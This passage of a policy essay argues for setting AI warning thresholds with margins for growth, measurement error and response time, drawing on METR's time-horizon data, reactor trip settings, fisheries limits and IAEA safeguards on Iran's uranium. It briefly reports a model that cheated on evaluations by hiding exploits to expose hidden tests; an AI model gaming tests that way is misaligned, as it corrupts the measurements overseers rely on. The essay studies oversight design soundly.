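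Besides random error, a change in the test can shift an estimate. When METR changed its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes (2.3 to 3.6 hours), although the model had not changed. If the warning threshold had been 3.4 hours, GPT-5 would have been below it on the old tasks and above it on the new ones. The March correction may have moved GPT-5 back below the threshold, since a 10% cut in the estimate would have been enough. Regulators should therefore specify which version of the test a threshold applies to. When evaluators replace the test, they should run some older models on both versions and use the results to convert the threshold.

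The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026) reported that time horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times lower for work that involves looking at a computer screen. A margin of 7 or even 12 times is much smaller than that difference, so the warning and the red line have to be measured on the same kind of task.

A test can also measure only up to a limit. Since May 2026, METR has called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current task set, and in January only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had a measured human time. Evaluators using that test could see a model approach the warning threshold but could not reliably tell whether it had reached a red line at 40 hours. This is another reason to set the warning well below the red line, where the test is still reliable.

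According to Newsroom America, the latest update adds tasks that would take people far longer. The problem remains, though. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published this round of METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they warn in the full title that the abilities are "getting harder to measure".

Allowing one month for results is realistic for ordinary testing. METR's evaluations of time horizons typically take at least one to two weeks, and METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days for its September report. Deeper investigations take longer. METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, and the report came out a week later. If results took three months instead of one, the margin at a four-month doubling time would grow to a factor of about 10, and the warning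 threshold would drop to 4 hours.

Evaluators often know that a test understates a model's ability but seldom know by how much. METR ran OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks with two sets of supporting software and measured a time horizon of 94 minutes with one and 78 with the other. The gap is about 0.27 doublings, and a regulator who had only the lower result should add that amount to the safety margin.

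Cheating also makes the estimate ambiguous. METR (2026) found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. For instance, the model hid exploits in its submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. Counting them as successes gives a higher estimate, even though the model has not done the task. A regulator could reasonably use the higher estimate for a red line on cyberattacks, which is partly about finding unintended ways into a system.

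Of all the inputs, the four-month response time has the least evidence behind it. It covers technical work, such as building filters and securing weights, and the time officials need to meet, argue and decide. A regulator could replace the guess with a measurement by rehearsing the response with a developer before any model reaches the warning threshold.

### Reactor settings and fish stocks

Engineers and fisheries scientists have set margins in much this way for decades.

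Section 50.36 of the US nuclear regulations requires safety limits on reactor variables such as pressure and temperature to protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one of these limits, the operator must shut it down. The operator must also set protective equipment to act automatically at a lower level, chosen so that the equipment corrects the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit.

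To find the setting, engineers first calculate how far the variable would keep moving while the equipment responds, and subtract that from the safety limit. They then subtract an allowance for instrument error, including sensor drift between calibrations. Suppose the safety limit is 100 units, the pressure rises by 2 units a second and the equipment takes 3 seconds to respond. The first step gives 94. If the instrument may be wrong by 4 units, the setting is 90. US regulators generally look for a 95% probability that the equipment will act in time.

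These are the same parts as in the AI formula, weighted differently. A reactor sensor reads continuously and the equipment acts in seconds, so little of the margin covers waiting. An AI regulator might test four times a year and respond through meetings, so waiting and responding take up most of the margin in the worked example. Reactor engineers also understand how pressure rises in an accident far better than anyone understands how AI abilities grow.

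Fisheries scientists have an instrument problem closer to that of AI evaluators, since they cannot count the fish. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on North Atlantic fishing, defines a limit for many stocks, a weight of spawning fish below which the stock may fail to reproduce properly. It then sets a higher, precautionary level:

precautionary level = limit × exp(1.645 × error)

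The error is the standard deviation of the stock estimate on a natural logarithmic scale. ICES uses 0.2 when scientists have no better figure, which makes the precautionary level exp(1.645 × 0.2), or about 1.39, times the limit. If the limit is 100,000 tonnes, the precautionary level is about 139,000 tonnes. When the estimate is at that level, there is about a 5% chance that the true stock is below the limit. The margin goes above the limit instead of below it because the danger is a stock that is too small, but the multiplier of 1.645 and the reasoning are the same as in the AI formula.

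This method covers only measurement error. ICES handles change over time separately by forecasting the stock and renewing its advice, usually every year. A regulator who copied the factor of 1.4 without the forecast would have almost no protection against a quantity that doubles every four months. A margin based on random error can also be too small if the errors run in the same direction. Fisheries scientists sometimes find, as new data arrive, that they overestimated a stock several years running. METR's revisions of its own figures give reason to expect something similar in AI.

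### Compute buffers and the EU Code of Practice

The first AI companies to leave margins measured them in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months regardless. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies planned to set their test thresholds low enough to leave a safety buffer between rounds of testing.

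Fourfold is 2 doublings and sixfold is about 2.6, so the buffers look similar to the margins in the worked example. But nobody knew how much dangerous ability a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring. If a company's effective compute grew tenfold each year, it would take about seven months to grow fourfold, and the calendar rule would have required two rounds of tests by then. So the compute rule mattered mainly inside a single large training run, where growth can be much faster.

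Both companies later moved away from these numbers. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold increase only as one sign that a new model needed a full assessment, and let six months of other improvements accumulate instead of three. By 2026 it was judging its position in periodic risk reports. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, adopted in February 2025, allow for growth between tests by marking the point from which a model might reach a critical level before the next round. But without a published figure, outsiders cannot check whether the margin is large enough.

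The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, has an explicit requirement for a margin. The text is in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs must divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. When it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that takes account of:

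- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model improving after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's abilities, and how accurate similar assessments have been
- failures of the safeguards, for instance because users get round them

The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range or a probability distribution and draw on joint forecasts with other companies. Before it puts the model on the market, it must explain its margins to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI oversight, and describe the foreseeable conditions in which its reasoning would no longer hold.

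The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and gives no formula for calculating it. A company that complies still has to produce most of the inputs, since its timeline estimate contains a growth rate and its record of past assessments gives a measurement error. The missing input is the response time. The Code tells companies to act before going further if they can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, but "soon" could mean a week or a year. The AI Office could get this number by asking each company how long its next set of safeguards would take to build.

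The Code also covers failing safeguards, which the formula leaves out. If a red line depends on safeguards, as in the Seoul commitments, a broken safeguard can suddenly put a model over the line even if its capabilities haven't grown. No margin on a capability scale can warn of that, so the regulator has to test the safeguards separately.

### Judging by the upper end of the range

Raman and colleagues, who wanted thresholds set at a "substantial" increase in risk, also described two ways to compare a result with a threshold. Evaluators can check whether the average estimate is below the threshold or, more cautiously, whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. If the interval includes the threshold, they should test a larger sample until they can tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

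The choice between the two mattered at Anthropic this autumn. The company has a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up its own research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires overall progress to run at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time the threshold is met, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

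In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached its threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. METR then spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark results showed progress running 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The average was just under the threshold of 2, but the upper end of the interval was above it. METR judged the overall figure to be about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3.

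Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

A warning threshold would have helped here. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 implies an error of about 0.23 doublings, so allowing for measurement error alone would put the warning at about 1.5. Anthropic's technical card for its Haiku 5.5 model had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. With a warning at 1.5, the reported 1.7 would already have triggered the work that the company wanted finished by the time the speed-up reached 2.

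According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. Outsiders can compare the published range with the threshold, but they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning behind it, and no margin can fix that. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real speed-up.

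### What a false alarm costs

The multiplier 1.645 accepts a 5% chance of missing the red line, and someone has to decide whether 5% is right. The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose p is the chance that the model will reach the red line before people can finish responding. If they give no warning, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If they do, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, such as a delayed product and safeguards that nobody needed. A warning is the cheaper choice when

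p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/21, or just under 5%. In the example with a four-month doubling time, a model measured at 5 hours has about a 2% chance of reaching 40 hours within the eight months it would take to test again, get results and respond. A model measured at 7 hours has about a 15% chance. Under the rule, only the second model triggers a warning.

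People will disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but this affects the warning less than the growth rate does. If a miss is only 4 times as bad, the regulator should accept a 20% chance of one, and the warning moves up to 7.5 hours. If it is 100 times as bad, the regulator should accept a 1% chance, and the warning moves down to 4.5 hours. Changing the doubling time from seven months to 89 days moves the warning from 10.2 hours to 3.4, so a regulator with limited time should spend it on estimating the growth rate.

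The rule also assumes that the response works. If the response prevents the harm only half the time, a warning is worth half as much, and the chance needed to justify one rises to 1/11, or 9%. Regulators therefore have a good reason to prepare, since an unprepared regulator would be right to warn less often.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, because it struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that how to weigh harm, benefit and the cost of precautions against each other is a choice about values. These are fair objections to using the rule to decide how much harm society should accept, but they have less force here, because the red line already exists and the rule only helps to decide how early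 to start work. Ziosi and colleagues also describe a method from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures. Trying several cost ratios, as above, is a simple form of it.

### Too many alarms

The strongest practical objection to wide margins is that they would keep everyone on alert all the time. With a four-month doubling time, a developer whose models improve steadily would pass the warning threshold about 11 months before the red line, and its competitors would be close behind. If a regulator set red lines for cyberattacks, biology and self-improvement, every leading company might be under at least one warning permanently, and staff who see a warning every week learn to ignore it.

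If a developer does go on to reach the red line, those 11 months are the time the margin is meant to provide. A warning is a false alarm when the model's progress stops short of the line, or when its test scores rise faster than its ability to do harm.

Some evidence suggests that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that the real tasks AI can handle are much shorter than benchmarks imply. It also reports that the length of task AI could handle at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. METR's newest tests indicate a similar gap between scores and real ability for work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations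 AI models designed for them useful.

How much this matters depends on the red line. Success at breaking into a computer is easy to check, much like success on a benchmark, so benchmark growth is a fair guide to the danger of cyberattacks. Running a research programme without people depends more on judgement, so a warning for that red line based on coding tasks would come too early.

A developer that finds the margin too wide can narrow it. Suppose it tests every month, gets results in two weeks, prepares its safeguards so that it can respond in two months, and halves the measurement error. With a four-month doubling time, the margin falls from 7.1 times to 2.4 and the warning moves up from 5.7 hours to 16.4. The warning could not go much higher, because METR does not consider the test's measurements reliable beyond 16 hours. A regulator could allow a later warning for developers that test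 faster and prove they are ready to respond.

If the first warning only triggers extra tests and a report, it costs little, so the cost rule supports an early warning even when the chance of reaching the red line is small. The objection is much stronger against a single warning that stops a project, because a false alarm would then be expensive and developers would dispute every warning.

The margin should also be able to shrink. If several rounds of tests showed that the doubling time had gone back to seven months, the warning in the example would move up from 5.7 hours to 10.2, and a model at 8 hours would come off the warning list without anyone having to argue for an exception.

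## Measuring the margin in time: nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have set a margin of this kind since the 1970s, and they measure it in time. They estimate how long a state would need to turn its uranium or plutonium into bomb parts, and use that estimate to decide how often to check the material.

The red line comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Almost every state that had no nuclear weapons at the time has since promised never to make them. These states are still allowed to run reactors, so many of them hold material that could go into a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that they do not divert it. Its standard agreement aims at "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but does not give a number for either.

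The numbers came from an advisory group of technical experts, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) by Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation. The group worked on them for several years and submitted its estimates in 1977, calling them provisional guidelines.

### How the schedule works

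The IAEA defines its safeguards terms in its *Safeguards Glossary*, last revised in 2022. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive device. It includes an allowance for manufacturing waste. For plutonium the amount is 8 kg. For uranium it depends on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, above the roughly 0.7% found in natural uranium. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20% or more, and 75 kg in uranium below 20%.

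Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state already has all the plants it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the device. The estimate therefore covers only the conversion itself, and leaves out transport and final assembly.

The timeliness goal is the period within which inspectors aim to detect a diversion. Cochran quoted the goals from the previous edition of the glossary. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) still gave the same three intervals as typical.

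| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in chemical compounds such as oxide, or in unused fuel | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same inside used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

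If a state removes nuclear material from a store the day after an inspection, inspectors will not find out until their next visit. To catch the state before it has made the material into weapon parts, they must visit at intervals shorter than the conversion time. Metal takes less time to convert than reactor fuel, so inspectors check it much more often.

The official goals only partly meet that condition. A state that took highly enriched metal just after a visit could finish the parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back. For used fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goals match the longest conversion time the IAEA considers likely, so a state that converted the material faster would also finish before the inspectors returned. Cochran called the one-month goal puzzling because, under the agency's own definition, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion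 time. He added that limited budgets and resistance from member states kept actual inspections from meeting even these goals.

He found the conversion time for metal reasonable. In July 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory must have finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb within about nine days of receiving the metal, even though nobody had built such a weapon before. AI regulators could gather similar evidence by timing a skilled team on the last step towards a prohibited ability.

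A visit also has to detect that material is missing. If a state has taken a little material from ten of the 100 containers in a store, inspectors who measure 25 containers chosen at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the state has instead emptied a single container, the chance of including it is only 25%, so inspectors also make quick, rough checks on many containers. Baker reported that the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, close to the 95% used in the margin formula.

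The agency no longer applies one schedule everywhere. IAEA (2022) said its new glossary reflects more attention to each state as a whole. Planners map the steps by which a particular state could obtain enough material for a bomb, and estimate the time available to detect each one. Where the agency has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can inspect some sites less often. It will draw that conclusion only if the state has accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

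### Iran's uranium

Conversion time starts once a state has the material. Breakout time covers the stage before that, and measures how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped observing its limits. The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers was meant to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year, up from a few months.

The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity at that enrichment. Even if Iran had recovered all the uranium-235, it would have had less than a third of the 25 kg for one bomb. To get the rest, it would have had to enrich a great deal of natural uranium with the limited number of centrifuges that the agreement allowed.

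The cap on enrichment mattered because most of the work comes early. About one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235. Leaving losses aside, a batch of 140 atoms shrinks to 27 at 3.67% enrichment, to fewer than two at 60%, and to just over one at 90%, which is weapon grade. A state that has enriched uranium to 60% has therefore removed nearly all the uranium-238 it needs to remove.

After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran went well past both limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, by the IAEA's calculation. At that enrichment, one significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) is contained in about 41.7 kg of uranium, so Iran had about 10.6 significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, based his warning that Iran could build as many as ten bombs on this figure. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

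Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichment, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Assuming an average enrichment of 4%, this stock would contain 344 kg of uranium-235, or 4.6 significant quantities on the 75 kg scale. It would be about 20 times as heavy as the more highly enriched stock but amount to less than half as many significant quantities, and the IAEA would check it once a year instead of once a month.

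The agency suspended its checks when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. In early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November 2025. The Persian text of Grossi's latest report, in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes these events.

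Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that after the Cairo agreement inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran research reactor and three other undamaged sites in Tehran. They could not enter the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. In February 2026 the agency was relying on commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched material. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that the agency could not provide information on the size, composition or location of the stockpile, and that its guidelines call for monthly checks on such material.

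The latest report, dated 13 November 2026, describes a worse situation. Since a second war began in February, inspectors have worked only at Bushehr, most recently from 12 to 15 September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). They have never visited a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared shortly before the 2025 strikes. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported that inspectors had planned to visit on the day those strikes began, and that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds any nuclear material.

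By then the IAEA had missed every monthly check on the stockpile for seventeen months. The conversion time for highly enriched uranium in a compound is at most three weeks, so the schedule no longer gives any warning. The missed checks don't show that Iran has diverted anything, and the agency concludes only that it cannot rule out diversion. The conversion time also assumes working plants, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged much of what Iran had.

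Under safeguards rules, the IAEA can report a state without proof of diversion. Baker explained that being unable to verify compliance is enough in principle, though in practice the agency usually waits for clearer evidence of a serious violation. An AI regulator could apply the same principle to developers who refuse a test or whose results are inconclusive. Otherwise, a developer near the warning threshold would have a reason to make itself hard to test.

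### Whether the quantities are too high

The schedule depends on the significant quantities, which critics have long argued are too large. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) called for the IAEA to cut them about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. Cochran and Paine estimated that the same design with 3 kg would still produce 1,000 tons, enough to wreck about 40 city blocks. In 1951 the United States tested devices of about that yield with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium or 5 to 6 kg of highly enriched uranium.

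They also gave an example of how the choice of significant quantity affects inspections. A fuel plant accumulates about 15 kg of plutonium in its pipes and machinery each year. Its operators can measure this residue to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. If the significant quantity is 8 kg, it takes about five years before the uncertainty could conceal that much plutonium and the IAEA becomes seriously concerned. If it is 1 kg, the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out within the first year.

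The IAEA's head of safeguards replied that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly and found too little reason to change them after considering the mass of material, its composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections. He also argued that inspectors have some chance of noticing the loss of any amount, so detection does not begin abruptly at 8 kg.

An IAEA spokesman, David Kyd, was blunter. He told the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, but its member states set the benchmarks. Lower benchmarks could easily double the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year. The nuclear industry also objected, saying it would have to refit its plants to measure smaller amounts. The 2022 glossary still has the old values.

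Much of the disagreement is over whom the inspectors should guard against. Cochran and Paine estimated that a state with little skill would need about 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium to build a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. The IAEA's values are only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as high, and manufacturing waste could explain some of the difference. The eightfold gap comes from assuming a skilled designer who accepts a much smaller explosion. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could build such a bomb. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, suggested a value between the two positions, at most 4 kg of plutonium.

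Cochran and Paine were right that many states now have the necessary skills, and that a state could collect one bomb's worth of material from several stores, each holding less than a significant quantity. The IAEA's concern about cost is also reasonable, but it should not present a budget limit as an estimate of how much material a bomb needs. A regulator setting a warning threshold for AI could publish both the level at which it thinks the danger begins and the level it can afford to check. The public could then see the gap and debate whether to pay to close it.

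The dispute makes little practical difference for Iran. Its 60% stock would count as 88 significant quantities on Cochran and Paine's scale instead of 10.6, but a state needs only one to be dangerous. The choice of scale matters much more for a small stock, which may count as less than one significant quantity on the current scale and so get far fewer checks.

The change at 20% enrichment causes a separate problem. A state with 370 kg of uranium at 19.9% has 73.6 kg of uranium-235, which is just below one significant quantity and has a one-year detection goal. If it enriched the same uranium slightly further, it would have nearly three significant quantities and a one-month detection goal. Cochran made a similar calculation, noting that further enrichment would turn one low-enriched significant quantity into three. An AI framework with a few broad zones can have the same flaw, because a developer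 can stop just below a boundary and keep almost all of the capability.

### What happens after detection

Even perfect detection would not guarantee enough time to respond. Cochran argued that a month, or a conversion time of 7 to 10 days, was far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from making a weapon, and too short even for IAEA staff to write a report and for the agency's board to consider it and refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The inspection schedule is based on conversion time and leaves out response time, which the margin formula for AI includes. If the response takes longer than the conversion, even daily inspections cannot prevent the harm. The only remedies are to prepare a faster response or to keep the state further from a weapon. The 2015 agreement took the second approach, since a state that still needs a year to make a weapon can be caught and pressed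 to stop before it finishes.

The treaty also does not specify what the response should be, and Baker noted that it sets no penalties. The IAEA can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of equipment and suspend a state's membership privileges. Any further response is up to other governments.

Iran shows how slow and unpredictable this can be. The board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, citing failures that went back to 2019. It referred the case to the Security Council only in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported. By then other governments had acted. Israel's first strikes came the day after the June 2025 vote, and The Business Times noted that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months.

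Iran now accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the attacks. On 18 November 2026, Iran, Russia and China declared that full inspections could resume only once attacks and threats ended, while the United States, France, Germany and Britain replied that no state may suspend its agreement on its own (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). A state that expects to be bombed over what inspectors find has a reason to keep them out. Rival governments that agree on AI thresholds would therefore need to settle the likely response, and its limits, before anyone crosses one.

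Detection alone can still be useful, because the risk of being caught can deter a state from trying. Baker found in 2023 that no state had ever attempted to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive agreements. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran had instead used secret facilities, which those agreements were not designed to find. Regular checks on declared material seem to have worked, or at least persuaded states to look for another way. The Additional Protocol was a response to those secret programmes, but Baker found that inspectors still rely heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look.

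### What could play the part of uranium in AI

Baker examined whether any of this could carry over to AI treaties and found real similarities. Nuclear plants and data centres both have legitimate uses and hold secrets, and both belong to companies as well as governments. Inspectors could also keep accounts of something physical in both cases, which for AI would be the specialised chips that developers need for large training runs. The supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than that for uranium. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those states had overcome in nuclear arms control. The preparation would include inspection methods that do not expose a company's data and software.

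That conclusion covers training that needs thousands of chips, and there the idea of conversion time works fairly well. Chips correspond more closely to centrifuges than to uranium, because they determine how fast a developer can reach the red line:

time to reach the line = operations still needed / (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Suppose a prohibited model takes 10²⁶ operations to train from scratch, 10²³ operations of further training can turn an existing permitted model into a prohibited one, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The two training figures are invented.

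| Starting point | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| No model yet | 116 days | 12 days |
| A permitted model close to the line | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |

Real projects take longer, since people have to prepare data and repair failures, and short runs rarely use so many chips efficiently, but the pattern matches the IAEA's table. A monthly inspection would catch the training run on 10,000 chips in time but not the one on 100,000, so larger data centres would need more frequent checks. For a permitted model close to the line, inspectors could not visit often enough. The IAEA's assumption that a state has everything else ready would also be sensible here, because a developer may already have the data and software for the last step.

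The comparison fails more seriously once a model exists. Nuclear accounting depends on uranium no longer being in a store after someone takes it. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts the stock finds nothing missing. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. One copy is also enough for any number of users, whereas each bomb needs its own material.

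Lost knowledge is also harder to recover for model weights than for uranium. If Iran let inspectors back in, they could weigh its uranium, measure the enrichment and compare the result with the 440.9 kg they last recorded. After 17 months without access to a data centre, inspectors could check every machine and still not know whether somebody had copied the weights, so a gap in monitoring may have to count as a loss.

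Measurement is also weaker for AI. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards, and AI has no equivalent that can detect harmful behaviour in advance. Methods for interpreting models' inner workings are not yet mature enough for experts to accept their results as conclusive. Baker pointed out that centrifuges also shed traces of uranium, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. AI training leaves no obvious equivalent, so a hidden training run would be harder to discover by sampling than a hidden enrichment plant.

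Another nuclear method may suit model weights better than counting. Under the 1987 and 1991 missile treaties, American and Soviet monitors lived beside a few of each other's missile factories and checked everything leaving that was large enough to be a banned missile. A government could similarly monitor and limit the data leaving a data centre that holds a dangerous model. At one megabit a second, the same terabyte would take 93 days to copy, so a monthly check could catch the copying before it finished. The limit would be practical only for models that few people use, since a public service sends out far more data than that. It also would not stop an employee from carrying a disk out of the building, so guards would have to check what people take out.

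Scheduled inspections can't provide the margin for models that are already close to a red line. The warning has to come while months still remain, which usually means before the large training run starts. The states that negotiated with Iran in 2015 took the same approach when they limited its centrifuges and low-enriched uranium years before it had weapons-usable material.

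## Deciding what each warning level obliges a developer to do

A regulator has to decide in advance what a developer must do at each warning level, because there may be too little time to work out a response once a model is close to a red line.

The least demanding duty is to test more often, which takes some staff time and computing and reduces the growth that can go unnoticed between tests. Telling an authority about the result is almost as easy. Admitting outside evaluators is harder, because the developer must give people it does not employ access to an unreleased model and sometimes to confidential records. Strengthening security and safeguards can take engineers months. Restricting deployment, for instance to vetted customers, loses revenue, and pausing training leaves expensive chips idle while competitors catch up.

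Cost is a reasonable guide to the order of these duties, but when each one is needed also matters. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, so security has to be in place before the model develops a dangerous ability, while limits on customers can wait until the model is on sale. Many companies have promised the heavier duties in their written policies. When METR compared twelve company policies in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

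### What each level has to specify

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a small example of a complete duty, which applies to the company's own training runs. Software monitors the models and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

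The rule has a trigger (the likely violation), a deadline (30 minutes), recipients (the three teams) and an exit condition (proof that the alarm was false). It also requires the activity to stop if nobody is sure whether the alarm was false.

Without a clear trigger, people argue about whether the model has reached the level instead of acting. A developer with no deadline can agree to strengthen its security and still be working on it when the model crosses the red line.

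Each warning should go to someone who can act on it and whom the developer cannot remove. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, outsiders could not easily tell who inside the company was receiving its warnings that summer. Sending them to a regulator would have avoided the problem.

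A duty without an exit condition may end whenever the developer loses patience, or it may never end. A developer that expects it never to end will strongly resist it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports one exit condition, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would agree on limits and not cross them until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. This works only if the milestone is specific enough for an outsider to check.

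In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five company frameworks with international risk management standards. They recommended specifying in advance which decisions a test result can lead to, such as proceeding, strengthening safeguards, withholding release or stopping development. They also wanted developers to settle who takes part in the decision, when outside experts must join, and what to do if the evidence is insufficient.

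### Reactor oversight in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a ladder of this kind since 1 April 2000. Its inspectors examine each reactor continuously, and the operator submits nearly two dozen performance indicators every quarter. The NRC gives each inspection finding and each indicator a colour. For most inspection findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down.

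| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than one in a million |
| White | One in a million to one in 100,000 |
| Yellow | One in 100,000 to one in 10,000 |
| Red | More than one in 10,000 |

Suppose a broken pump would add 120 in a million to the chance of core damage if it stayed broken for a year. If the operator finds the fault after three months, the increase is 30 in a million, which is yellow. If it finds the fault after a week, the increase is about 2.3 in a million, which is white. An operator therefore gains by finding its own faults early.

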